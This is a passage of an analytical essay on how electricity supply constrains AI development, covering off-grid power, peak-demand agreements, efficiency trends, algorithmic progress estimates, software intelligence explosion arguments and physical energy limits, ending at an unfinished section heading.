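Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a gas plant for a one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion, which would add 13 per cent to Epoch AI's construction cost. That is about $74 per megawatt-hour when spread over the plant's life by Epoch AI's method for buildings. Fuel would add about $34 if gas cost $4 per million British thermal units and the plant turned 40 per cent of the gas's energy into electricity. The total of about $108, before maintenance, is higher than the grid price of $83 but hardly changes the cost of the site. If the chips are already there, a plant that lets the site open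 eight months early saves as much as it cost to build (own arithmetic, with an assumed gas price and efficiency).

Michael Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, counts 59 data centres that plan to generate a total of about 90 gigawatts themselves, more than a quarter of all the capacity planned in the United States. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) counts more than 130 gigawatts of proposals, and reports that developers choose equipment for speed even though this power costs more. Holbrook and colleagues, who count only binding orders for equipment, find 75 gigawatts. They expect only about three gigawatts of American data-centre capacity to run on self-generated power by the end of 2026. If that amount doubled every year, it would reach 48 gigawatts at the end of 2030 (own arithmetic), a large contribution but still less than today's binding orders.

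Large gas turbines are slow to arrive and rising in price, Latitude Media reports, so developers have been buying smaller machines. According to Tom's Hardware, 29 turbines of 34 megawatts each were ordered for OpenAI's site in Abilene. In Shackelford County, Texas, OpenAI plans to power 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment with more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together, the engines can produce at least 2.1 gigawatts, about 50% more than the computers need (own arithmetic). Some of the extra capacity is for cooling, and a site without a grid connection also needs spare engines in case others fail.

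Holbrook and colleagues report that the number of manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. This is good evidence for the view that electricity is an affordable cost. When one kind of machine ran short, high prices brought in companies that made other kinds, and developers who had insisted on large turbines learned to use hundreds of engines instead.

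Money doesn't remove every obstacle, though. Lenders want a customer who has signed a long contract, customers want a believable opening date, and the developer can't offer one until it has paid deposits on the equipment. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the analysis by Holbrook and colleagues, reports that utilities increasingly demand large deposits too, so the grid has lost some of its financial advantage.

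Then the developer needs an air permit. American rules are based on how much of each pollutant a plant would emit if it ran at full capacity all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant generally needs a full federal review, which can add years. Developers can stay under the threshold by agreeing to limit the plant's hours or fuel, or they can look for a more lenient state. xAI's Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. Opponents are challenging the temporary turbines' exemption in federal court.

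Off-grid sites can later run into problems with fuel supply and reliability. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The rejection could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, the gas turbines at a much smaller off-grid site in Virginia went down for 24 hours, and the operator had to run diesel generators. An off-grid site has to build its own reserve because it can't spread the risk of breakdowns across hundreds of power plants, as a grid does.

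### Solar power and batteries

Solar farms don't need gas pipelines or turbines, but panels in a sunny place average only about a fifth of their maximum output. Supplying a steady gigawatt therefore takes about five gigawatts of panels, plus perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. If installed panels cost $1 per watt and batteries $150 per kilowatt-hour, the system would cost about $7.7 billion. The electricity would then cost about $114 per megawatt-hour, close to the estimate for gas (own arithmetic with assumed prices).

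A developer could afford this, but would need about 100 square kilometres of land, assuming two hectares per megawatt. Batteries sized for one night would run out in a cloudy week, so the site would also need gas engines or a grid connection. ITIF (2025), a report from a technology policy institute in Washington, says that solar is quicker to build than other sources but harder to permit, and that good sites are often far from where people need the power. According to the report, new nuclear plants will take at least a decade.

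Solar power can help even if it doesn't run a data centre by itself. Energy Central argues that solar farms with batteries can supply the grid at peak times more cheaply than new gas turbines. Every gigawatt they supply at the peak frees grid capacity for other customers.

### Agreements to use less power at peak times

Grids need enough power plants for the busiest hours of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre could connect without waiting for new plants if its operator agrees to cut its demand in the busiest hours. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts but demand is usually only 80, and a new data centre would use ten. The grid can supply it in full until other demand passes 90. If other demand reaches 95, the data centre must cut its use to five.

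*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant new demand to the hourly records of 22 grid regions, which cover 95 per cent of American peak demand, and calculates how much of it operators would have to cut to stay within the peaks they already plan for. If the new customers gave up 0.25 per cent of their maximum yearly use, the grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand, rising to 98 gigawatts at 0.5 per cent and 126 at 1 per cent. The cuts would last 1.7 to 2.5 hours on average, and in nearly 90 per cent of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half their power.

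A site that costs $8.5 billion a year would waste about $21 million if it lost 0.25 per cent of its computing. A battery could often prevent this loss by covering the two-hour cuts that the Nicholas Institute (2025) describes. At the price assumed above, enough storage to run one gigawatt for two and a half hours would cost about $375 million, or 1 per cent of the site's capital cost (own arithmetic). Some cuts would last longer than average, and the site would have to slow down if the battery ran out.

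In theory, this is by far the cheapest way around the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the potential of about 100 gigawatts to four or five projects the size of Stargate, the $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. But Norris and colleagues didn't model transmission limits, and local lines often delay connections. They also ignored how slowly some power plants start up, and they say the country will still need new plants and lines.

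The potential is also uneven. In ERCOT's region, it ranges from 6.5 gigawatts with a 0.25 per cent cut to 14.7 gigawatts with a 1 per cent cut. The most credible applicants in the Texas queue alone want 66 gigawatts. Cutting demand could therefore help the projects at the front of the queue, but not most of the others.

### Training at several sites

Developers can also divide a training run among places that each have some spare power. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the sites then exchange corrections to keep the copies the same. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, a full set of corrections is 16 trillion bits, which would take 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 trillion bits per second (own arithmetic). Exchanging corrections less often saves time but may make the training less effective.

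A training run of 10 gigawatts would be hard to supply from one place, because the largest American power plant has a capacity of only about seven gigawatts (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Epoch AI has described how such a run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Splitting a run lets developers use scattered power, but it doesn't reduce the total amount needed. It also requires long fibre-optic links and wastes some computing time while sites wait for one another.

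### Will supply follow demand?

In a guide published by Epoch AI, Ostrovsky concludes that American power supply will probably keep up. US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all American industry used on average in 2025. But Ostrovsky argues that operators willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power too, and cites xAI, which used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days. The long period without growth in American power generation is weak evidence against this conclusion, because demand wasn't growing either and real electricity prices stayed roughly flat.

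This argument works better for one company than for a whole industry. A rich developer can outbid another customer for a turbine, but if the factories can't make more turbines, the higher price only changes who gets them. For the whole industry to get more power, higher prices must also increase the supply of equipment. So far they have done so more for engines and fuel cells than for large turbines, and they can do little when a pipeline is refused approval.

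Generating the electricity can also harm people who live nearby, and the developer's bill doesn't include that harm. Nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines at Colossus 1, according to an analysis that Ostrovsky cites. Axios reports that residents near the off-grid site in Virginia complained of burning lungs and constant noise when it ran on diesel.

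The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Ostrovsky reports that between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average, perhaps because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead.

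These side effects matter for the pace of AI because neighbours can use their votes to oppose projects. Latitude Media cites a count of at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that local opposition had delayed or blocked. Developers could win over some neighbours by paying for grid upgrades and cleaner equipment, and the calculations above suggest that they can afford to. If they don't, a town may refuse them however much they later offer.

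### Abundant power in China

China's ample electricity hasn't made up for its limited access to advanced chips. China connected 429 gigawatts of new power plants in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. About 83 per cent of this was wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their maximum. Even if they averaged only 15 per cent of it, they would supply about 53 gigawatts (own arithmetic), more than the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

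Yet China's best models still trail the best American ones. Cheap power can help Chinese developers a little by making less efficient chips more practical to run.

Money is another difference besides chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on training. How a country divides up its computing also matters. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China puts two-thirds of its computing into a single national project. The leading American developer would then have only one and a half to two times as much computing as that project (own arithmetic), although America as a whole would have far more.

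Europe also has far less AI computing than the United States. All of its major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

A shortage of chips can limit AI development in China while a shortage of power limits it in parts of the United States. China's experience therefore doesn't show that American developers, who have the chips, would gain nothing from more power.

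### Memory, money and safety

American developers are also short of chips. The IEA's warning about high-bandwidth memory is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that this memory now accounts for 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Part of the increase may be because chips now contain more memory, so it doesn't measure the shortage directly.

Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once if they all used leading models. At Cannell's estimate of one kilowatt per agent on GPUs, these agents would draw 33 to 171 gigawatts (own arithmetic). The total power capacity of AI data centres may well fall within this range by then, so it is hard to say whether memory or power would run out first. If memory ran out first, building more power plants would not allow more agents to run.

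Money is a less immediate constraint. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow more or use savings. Axios reports that S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk because of the company's spending on data centres. But in a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop computing from growing. Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

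Developers sometimes pause training even when they have chips, power and money. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models, and it paused more in September, both times because of problems with safety and security. More electricity would not have ended either pause, so a slow year for AI is not by itself evidence of a power shortage.

### When the cost becomes a limit

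The highest electricity price a site can pay without losing money follows from the cost formula. If $R$ is its yearly revenue, then

$$p_{\max} = \frac{R-K}{E}$$

With $K$ at $7.9 billion and $E$ at 8.76 terawatt-hours, a site that earns $10 billion a year can pay up to about $240 per megawatt-hour, and one that earns $20 billion can pay about $1,380 (own arithmetic with invented revenues). Both limits are well above the earlier estimates for gas and solar power, so the price of electricity alone is unlikely to stop a site with paying customers. But if competition pushed revenue down to around $8.5 billion, even $100 per megawatt-hour would be too much.

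Delay is more likely than cost to be the limit. Power doesn't hold up a gigawatt-scale site if the developer can arrange it, at whatever price, within the two years that Epoch AI allows for construction. But if arranging power takes five years and no payment can shorten the wait, the site can't open until then, even though the electricity itself would be cheap. A company that has already reserved engines and found a willing state can probably get power within two years, while one that orders a large turbine today probably can't.

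## How much capability can grow on a fixed power supply

A developer that has to wait five years for more electricity can meanwhile buy more efficient chips and find better methods. People who think energy limits AI expect those gains to be small or to run out soon, while those who think AI will improve itself expect them to matter more than any new power station. Past data suggest that AI can keep improving on constant power, though estimates of how fast vary enormously.

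### Growth rates with and without more power

The growth identity multiplies the yearly gains in power, operations per joule and algorithmic efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. This implies that operations per joule rose 1.25-fold a year. The paper's direct estimate, which divides a machine's peak speed by the peak power of its whole data centre, is 1.34-fold, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Rounding explains most of the difference, because the paper also gives a doubling time for power of 13 months, or growth of about 1.9-fold a year (own arithmetic). Nearly all the improvement in operations per joule came from new chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little.

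Studies of language models up to 2023 found that methods improved about threefold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year if power keeps growing as before, and fourfold if power stays fixed.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, puts the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged. The table shows the results of putting all of these estimates into the identity, along with a case in which methods stop improving (own arithmetic).

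| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth, power still growing | Yearly growth, power fixed | Years to grow 1,000-fold, power still growing | Years to grow 1,000-fold, power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 7.5 | 24 |
| 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 4-fold | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 6-fold | 15-fold | 8-fold | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 16-fold | 40-fold | 21-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 150-fold | 80-fold | 1.4 | 1.6 |

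Fixing the power supply divides yearly growth by about 1.9 in every row, but the resulting delay depends on how fast methods improve. To reach a 1,000-fold gain, a developer without new power takes 16 years longer than one with new power if methods have stopped improving, and about nine months longer if methods improve sixfold a year.

The fixed-power columns assume that the developer keeps replacing its chips. A company that doubles its power every year always has a young fleet, because half its capacity is new. If it stops growing and replaces a quarter of its chips each year, the average chip gets older, and the fleet suffers a one-time loss of about 15 per cent in operations per joule compared with the younger mix. Even at constant power, replacing a quarter of the computers and networks at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $6 billion a year, based on the earlier estimate of $24 billion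 for the full set (own arithmetic).

Genewein and colleagues hold spending constant instead of power. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation and methods for running models improve about threefold, so the computing cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year. This happens to match the fixed-power figure above, but the two may differ in future because chips can become cheaper without becoming more energy-efficient.

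### How fast methods really improve

The sixfold estimate comes from a common scale that Ho and colleagues built from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. An AI model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The scale lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

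They then separated computation from method with the equation

$$C = k\ln F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is the number of operations used for training, $k$ is the benefit of extra computation and $b$ is the quality of the method. To find $k$, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

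The equation also gives a rough estimate in units of capability. With training computation fixed, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. With power fixed, chips improving 1.34-fold a year would still let computation grow, adding about 0.05 more. Progress would then be 0.35 units a year instead of 0.55, a little over a third slower. Ho and colleagues also found that capability on their scale predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. By their formula, time horizons would double every six and a half months instead of every four (own arithmetic throughout).

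I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The three Llama generations give gains of 4-, 5- and 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to 50-fold. At fixed computation, capability could grow by anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Fixing the power supply would remove most of the progress at the low end of that range and very little at the high end. The calculation also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace if computation grew more slowly.

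Treating fixed training computation as fixed energy has another problem. From late 2024, the models that set new records were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That extra work uses electricity every time someone uses the model, but the equation counts only training. Some of the apparent improvement in methods is therefore a shift of energy use from training to inference.

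Better training data may also explain some of the gain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. The article agrees that software has been improving several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, but says that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If the data explanation is right, the electricity needed for this progress depends partly on where the data come from. Hiring experts to write problems takes little electricity, whereas having a large model generate and check millions of examples can take a lot.

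MIRI instead measured what it calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the least training computation used to reach a given level of capability falls. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The post's author expected about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

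In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the high figures came from including Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of computation to make up for weak methods. The author removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections remain, including that later models may have trained on material resembling the tests and that reasoning models again move some of the computation to inference.

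Catch-up progress shows how quickly energy stops being an obstacle for developers behind the frontier. Even a perfect measure of it wouldn't show how fast the best models can improve on fixed power, because developers can match an existing model with much less computation by training a small model on a large one's answers. They can't reach the next level this way, because no model at that level exists yet. The 6-fold row of the table is therefore a better guide to the frontier than the 16- or 60-fold rows, although it too is uncertain. As an example of catch-up progress, the critic expected the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model of September 2025, to fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to about 3 × 10²³ within a year. At 10¹² operations per joule, that would cut the electricity for training from about 1,060 megawatt-hours to 83 (own arithmetic).

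### What each joule buys in use

A developer with a fixed power supply has to run its models as well as train them, so the efficiency of both matters. The most striking figure comes from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs metered energy use in working data centres and included ordinary processors, idle reserve machines and cooling.

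The weak point is how Google defines the median energy per prompt. It ranks Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that handles the middle prompt in that ranking, and reports that model's average. Suppose 60 per cent of prompts go to a model that uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and 40 per cent go to one that uses 0.25. The median is 8 watt-hours. If Google then swaps the shares, the median falls to 0.25, a 32-fold improvement, even though neither model has changed and the average energy per prompt has fallen by only about a third (own arithmetic with invented numbers).

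Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the average. The median is a sensible measure of what an ordinary question uses, but total electricity depends on the average. They also left out training and didn't hold the quality of the answers constant. Sending easy questions to a small model saves energy, but the figure of 33 shouldn't be used in the growth identity as a yearly gain in efficiency.

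*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found a slower rate of improvement in models small enough to run on personal computers. Their accuracy divided by the power the machine draws rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year (own arithmetic), due to both better models and better chips. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so this measure captures little of the gain from solving much harder problems. It also divides by power instead of energy, so a model that takes ten times as long to answer at the same wattage, with the same accuracy, gets the same score.

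*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) divides energy by benchmark points instead, for openly available models on three hardware platforms. It finds that newer models are not detectably more efficient by this measure. Fitted lines show energy per point rising by 7 to 77 per cent a year, but the uncertainty includes no change or a fall. Scores rose over time, but reasoning models' energy use rose at least as fast on two of the three platforms.

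This is the best evidence in this group that capability needs energy, but it is weaker than it looks. Comparing models on the same platform leaves out the gains from new chips. The trend also covers every model, including inefficient ones that a developer short of power would not choose. The best models used between 1/32 and 1/5 as much energy per point as the oldest ones. Models that didn't use extended reasoning also improved on about the same energy, with a successor of the same size typically scoring 7.6 points more.

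Energy per point also understates progress on hard questions. If a model's score rises from 60 to 67.6 per cent at constant energy, the energy per point falls by only 11 per cent, even if previously only a model ten times as large could answer the extra questions (own arithmetic and example).

Prices show the same trend. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, though part of the drop comes from competition between sellers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work provides the lower end of that range, also note that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Developers use their savings to attempt something harder, so each year's record takes more computation than the last, even as earlier results become cheaper to match.

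### Where the savings go

*Photons = Tokens* describes the rise in total energy use when tokens become cheaper as an example of a rebound that the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. If the energy per token falls to a tenth and people use 20 times as many tokens, total energy use doubles. Genewein and colleagues give a reason to expect a rebound in computer security, where attackers and defenders each have to use more AI because the other side does.

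This rebound may show, as people often argue, that efficiency can't solve the problem AI's energy use creates for electricity grids. It doesn't show that AI needs more energy to improve, because the extra tokens are used for extra work. If the supply is fixed, total use can't rise, so different uses compete for the energy saved. A developer whose customers want 20 times as many tokens has to raise prices, turn some customers away or take power from research. Taking power from research would slow progress, but a profitable company might do it anyway.

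### How software could improve itself

So far, people have made most of the improvements in AI methods. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, each improvement in software would let the same computers run more of these automated researchers, or better ones, which could then find the next improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change the world, calls an accelerating loop of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

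Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles each time software becomes twice as efficient, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes twice as much work, they all take 12 months. If each takes three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the loop slows down (own arithmetic).

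In the accelerating case, the simple model predicts infinitely many doublings within four years. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the loop. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to flatten such a curve into an S-shape long before it became infinite, but say nobody knows when the flattening would start. That depends partly on how much further software can improve.

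Forethought argues that if a software intelligence explosion is possible, "hardware constraints are irrelevant" to AI becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Such an explosion would not require a new power station first, but whether it is possible depends partly on hardware, because the AI systems doing the research need computers both to think and to test their ideas.

A faster rise in capability wouldn't by itself prove that the loop had started. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress in the leading models nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The arrival of reasoning models is a more likely explanation than AI doing its own research. Their method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

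### Experiments take power too

A developer with one gigawatt could give a third of it to AI researchers and a third to their experiments. The first third would run about 333,000 researchers at one kilowatt each. The earlier example's large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations uses 139 gigawatt-hours, so a test at 1 per cent of that size uses about 1.4. The developer could run about 2,100 such tests a year, or one a year for every 160 researchers. If ideas need full-scale tests, the developer could run only 21 a year (own arithmetic).

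Much useful research needs far smaller tests, and 160 tireless researchers could prepare a single experiment very carefully. Still, after a certain point more thinking helps only if it can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a simple version, research output $R$ depends on thinking $L$ and computation for experiments $E$:

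$$R=\left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose AI increases the amount of thinking 100-fold while computation for experiments stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If $\sigma$ is 1 (where the formula becomes $\sqrt{LE}$), it rises tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it only doubles, and more thinking would not raise it further (own arithmetic).

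Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model implied that thinking can replace computation fairly easily. A second version implied the opposite. It assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the same amount of computation allows fewer useful tests each year. With data from only four companies, they couldn't settle which version is right.

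The history of AI gives some support to the second version. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a study in which a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran its own small tests. The team found that researchers had needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm the biggest advances, and couldn't simply scale up small versions. In that case, power would limit how fast software improves as well as how much computation it can use.

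I think this is the strongest argument that energy could slow a software loop. It isn't conclusive, because past researchers had more computation every year and so had less reason to learn how to predict large-scale results from small tests. A developer with a fixed power supply would have a strong reason to learn this. More efficient chips would also let it run about a third more tests of a given size each year.

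AI can already find some improvements to training code that take very little power to test. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and reports that the speedup they achieve has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. The company designed and ran this test itself, and a program's speed is easy to measure, so an AI can try many versions in an afternoon. The result doesn't show that AI can find the next major advance in method with so little power, or that developers' own heavily optimised code has nearly as much waste left to remove.

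### What a power cap can rule out

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* asks when limited power would prevent a self-improving AI from reaching infinite capability in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. It assumes that capability $I$ obeys

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\le \Phi(I)\,\phi(t)$$

Here $\phi$ is the rate at which the hardware can process information for learning, which depends on power, memory and data connections. $\Phi$ describes how strongly the AI's present capability speeds up further improvement. The paper proves that a blow-up is impossible if $\phi$ adds up to a finite amount over any finite time and

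$$\int_{I_0}^{\infty}\frac{dI}{\Phi(I)}=\infty$$

The integral is the total work the hardware must do to raise capability from its starting level $I_0$ to infinity. If that total is infinite, hardware that does a finite amount of work each year can never reach infinite capability. The total is infinite if $\Phi$ grows no faster than in proportion to capability.

The table shows the fastest growth the inequality allows when power is constant, capability starts at 1, and $\phi$ is 1 per year (own calculations).

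| How feedback depends on capability | After 0.9 years | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Phi = 1$ (no feedback) | 1.9 | 2 | 11 |
| $\Phi = I$ (proportional) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| $\Phi = I^2$ (squared) | 10 | Infinite | – |

Constant power alone therefore doesn't rule out a blow-up in this mathematics, since the last row also has constant power. The theorem doesn't require constant power either. Power that doubled every year would still add up to a finite amount over any finite time, so proportional feedback still couldn't produce a blow-up. A cap on power matters when capability brings in more power, for example because better AI earns more money to build power stations. If power grew in proportion to capability, proportional feedback would become squared feedback, and a cap would stop power from growing with capability.

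The theorem also constrains real AI less than it seems to. Its limit on $\phi$ depends on the most capability an AI can gain per bit erased, which nobody knows. If that maximum is for today's software, better software could raise it, and if it is for the best possible software, the limit on $\phi$ may be far too high to matter.

Capability, by the paper's standard measure, could never become infinite, with or without a power cap. The measure counts how far an AI's errors have fallen towards the lowest level possible, so it could rise no further once every error reached that level. A limit on blow-ups is more meaningful for quantities that have no maximum, such as effective compute.

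The theorem that rules out a blow-up still allows exponential growth, which never becomes infinite in a finite time but can be extremely fast by human standards. If the fixed-power rates in the first table lasted for ten years, effective compute would grow about a million-fold with methods improving threefold a year, and about a billion-fold with methods improving sixfold (own arithmetic).

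## How far energy use itself could grow

AI's power supply could grow over several decades, especially if AI learns to build power stations. Sunlight could provide hundreds of times the energy people use now, but steady exponential growth in energy use would reach that limit sooner than one might expect.

### When growth would run into the world's energy supply

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. Humanity uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts, about 360 times as much. If data centres doubled their use every year, as the leading AI supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025, they would reach 20 terawatts in eight or nine years. At their 2025 growth rate of 17 per cent, they would take nearly 40 years.

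The table shows how many years from 2025 it would take to reach several levels of power at different growth rates. The middle rate is the growth rate of AI-focused sites in 2025 (own arithmetic).

| Level | Terawatts | Doubling every year | Growing 50% a year | Growing 17% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's present electricity supply | 3.5 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| The world's present energy use | 20 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 |
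| One watt for each square metre of the Earth's surface | 510 | 13 | 22.5 | 58 |
| Solar panels on all the world's land | 6,000 | 17 | 29 | 74 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 53 | 90 | 233 |

These dates aren't forecasts. Doubling from 10 to 20 terawatts in one year would require adding about 23 times as much capacity as China connected in 2024 (own arithmetic). Nobody can build power stations nearly that fast now, so yearly doubling could continue only if construction changed completely.

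### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought estimate how many powers of ten effective compute could grow by before reaching physical limits. They call the paper a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

| Source of growth | Powers of ten |
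|---|---|
| Better software | about 13 |
| Better chips | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that, or about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world total. Davidson and colleagues think AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, the two increases would let AI use about 300,000 times as much energy on Earth.

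AI has already used up some of the first factor. Epoch AI estimates that AI capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would use nearly 0.9 per cent of the world's electricity if the sites ran at full power. Reaching 10 to 30 per cent would be only a 12- to 35-fold increase (own arithmetic).

The factor of 3,000 also looks high. Multiplying today's 20 terawatts by 3,000 gives 60,000 terawatts, about half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The 6,000 terawatts in the table above would require covering all land with solar panels. That figure comes from a design in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays by the physicist Damon Binder, and is 300 times today's energy use, or about 1,700 times today's electricity supply (own arithmetic). But using 300 instead of 3,000 lowers the total by only one power of ten, which hardly changes the result.

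The Sun's total output is several billion times those 60,000 terawatts, so Davidson and colleagues add a further billionfold increase for expansion into space. *Experience curves, large populations* (2020) had already suggested that settling the rest of the solar system would allow a billionfold increase in scale.

The figure for software is less certain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and guess that training a future model, which they call GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, software could become at least 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They add 4 to 12 powers of ten because a machine could learn from better material than people do and use better algorithms than evolution produced. The total is 9 to 17 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 13. If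 a model needed only 10²⁷ operations to learn as well as a person, the estimate would fall by two powers of ten.

For chips, they take the 200-fold gain that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu expected from present designs, then assume that new kinds of chip could approach Landauer's limit. They also assume that each operation erases only about ten bits. If it erased 1,000 bits, as assumed earlier for today's circuits, the room for improvement would be 100 times smaller.

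On these estimates, software and chips provide 19 of the 24 powers of ten available on Earth, and more energy provides only five. A developer who never got any more power could therefore still increase effective compute enormously. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, software alone would take about 17 years to reach its estimated limit (own arithmetic). But we can infer little from these estimates about how fast effective compute would grow or how much capability it would bring.

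### Machines that build power stations

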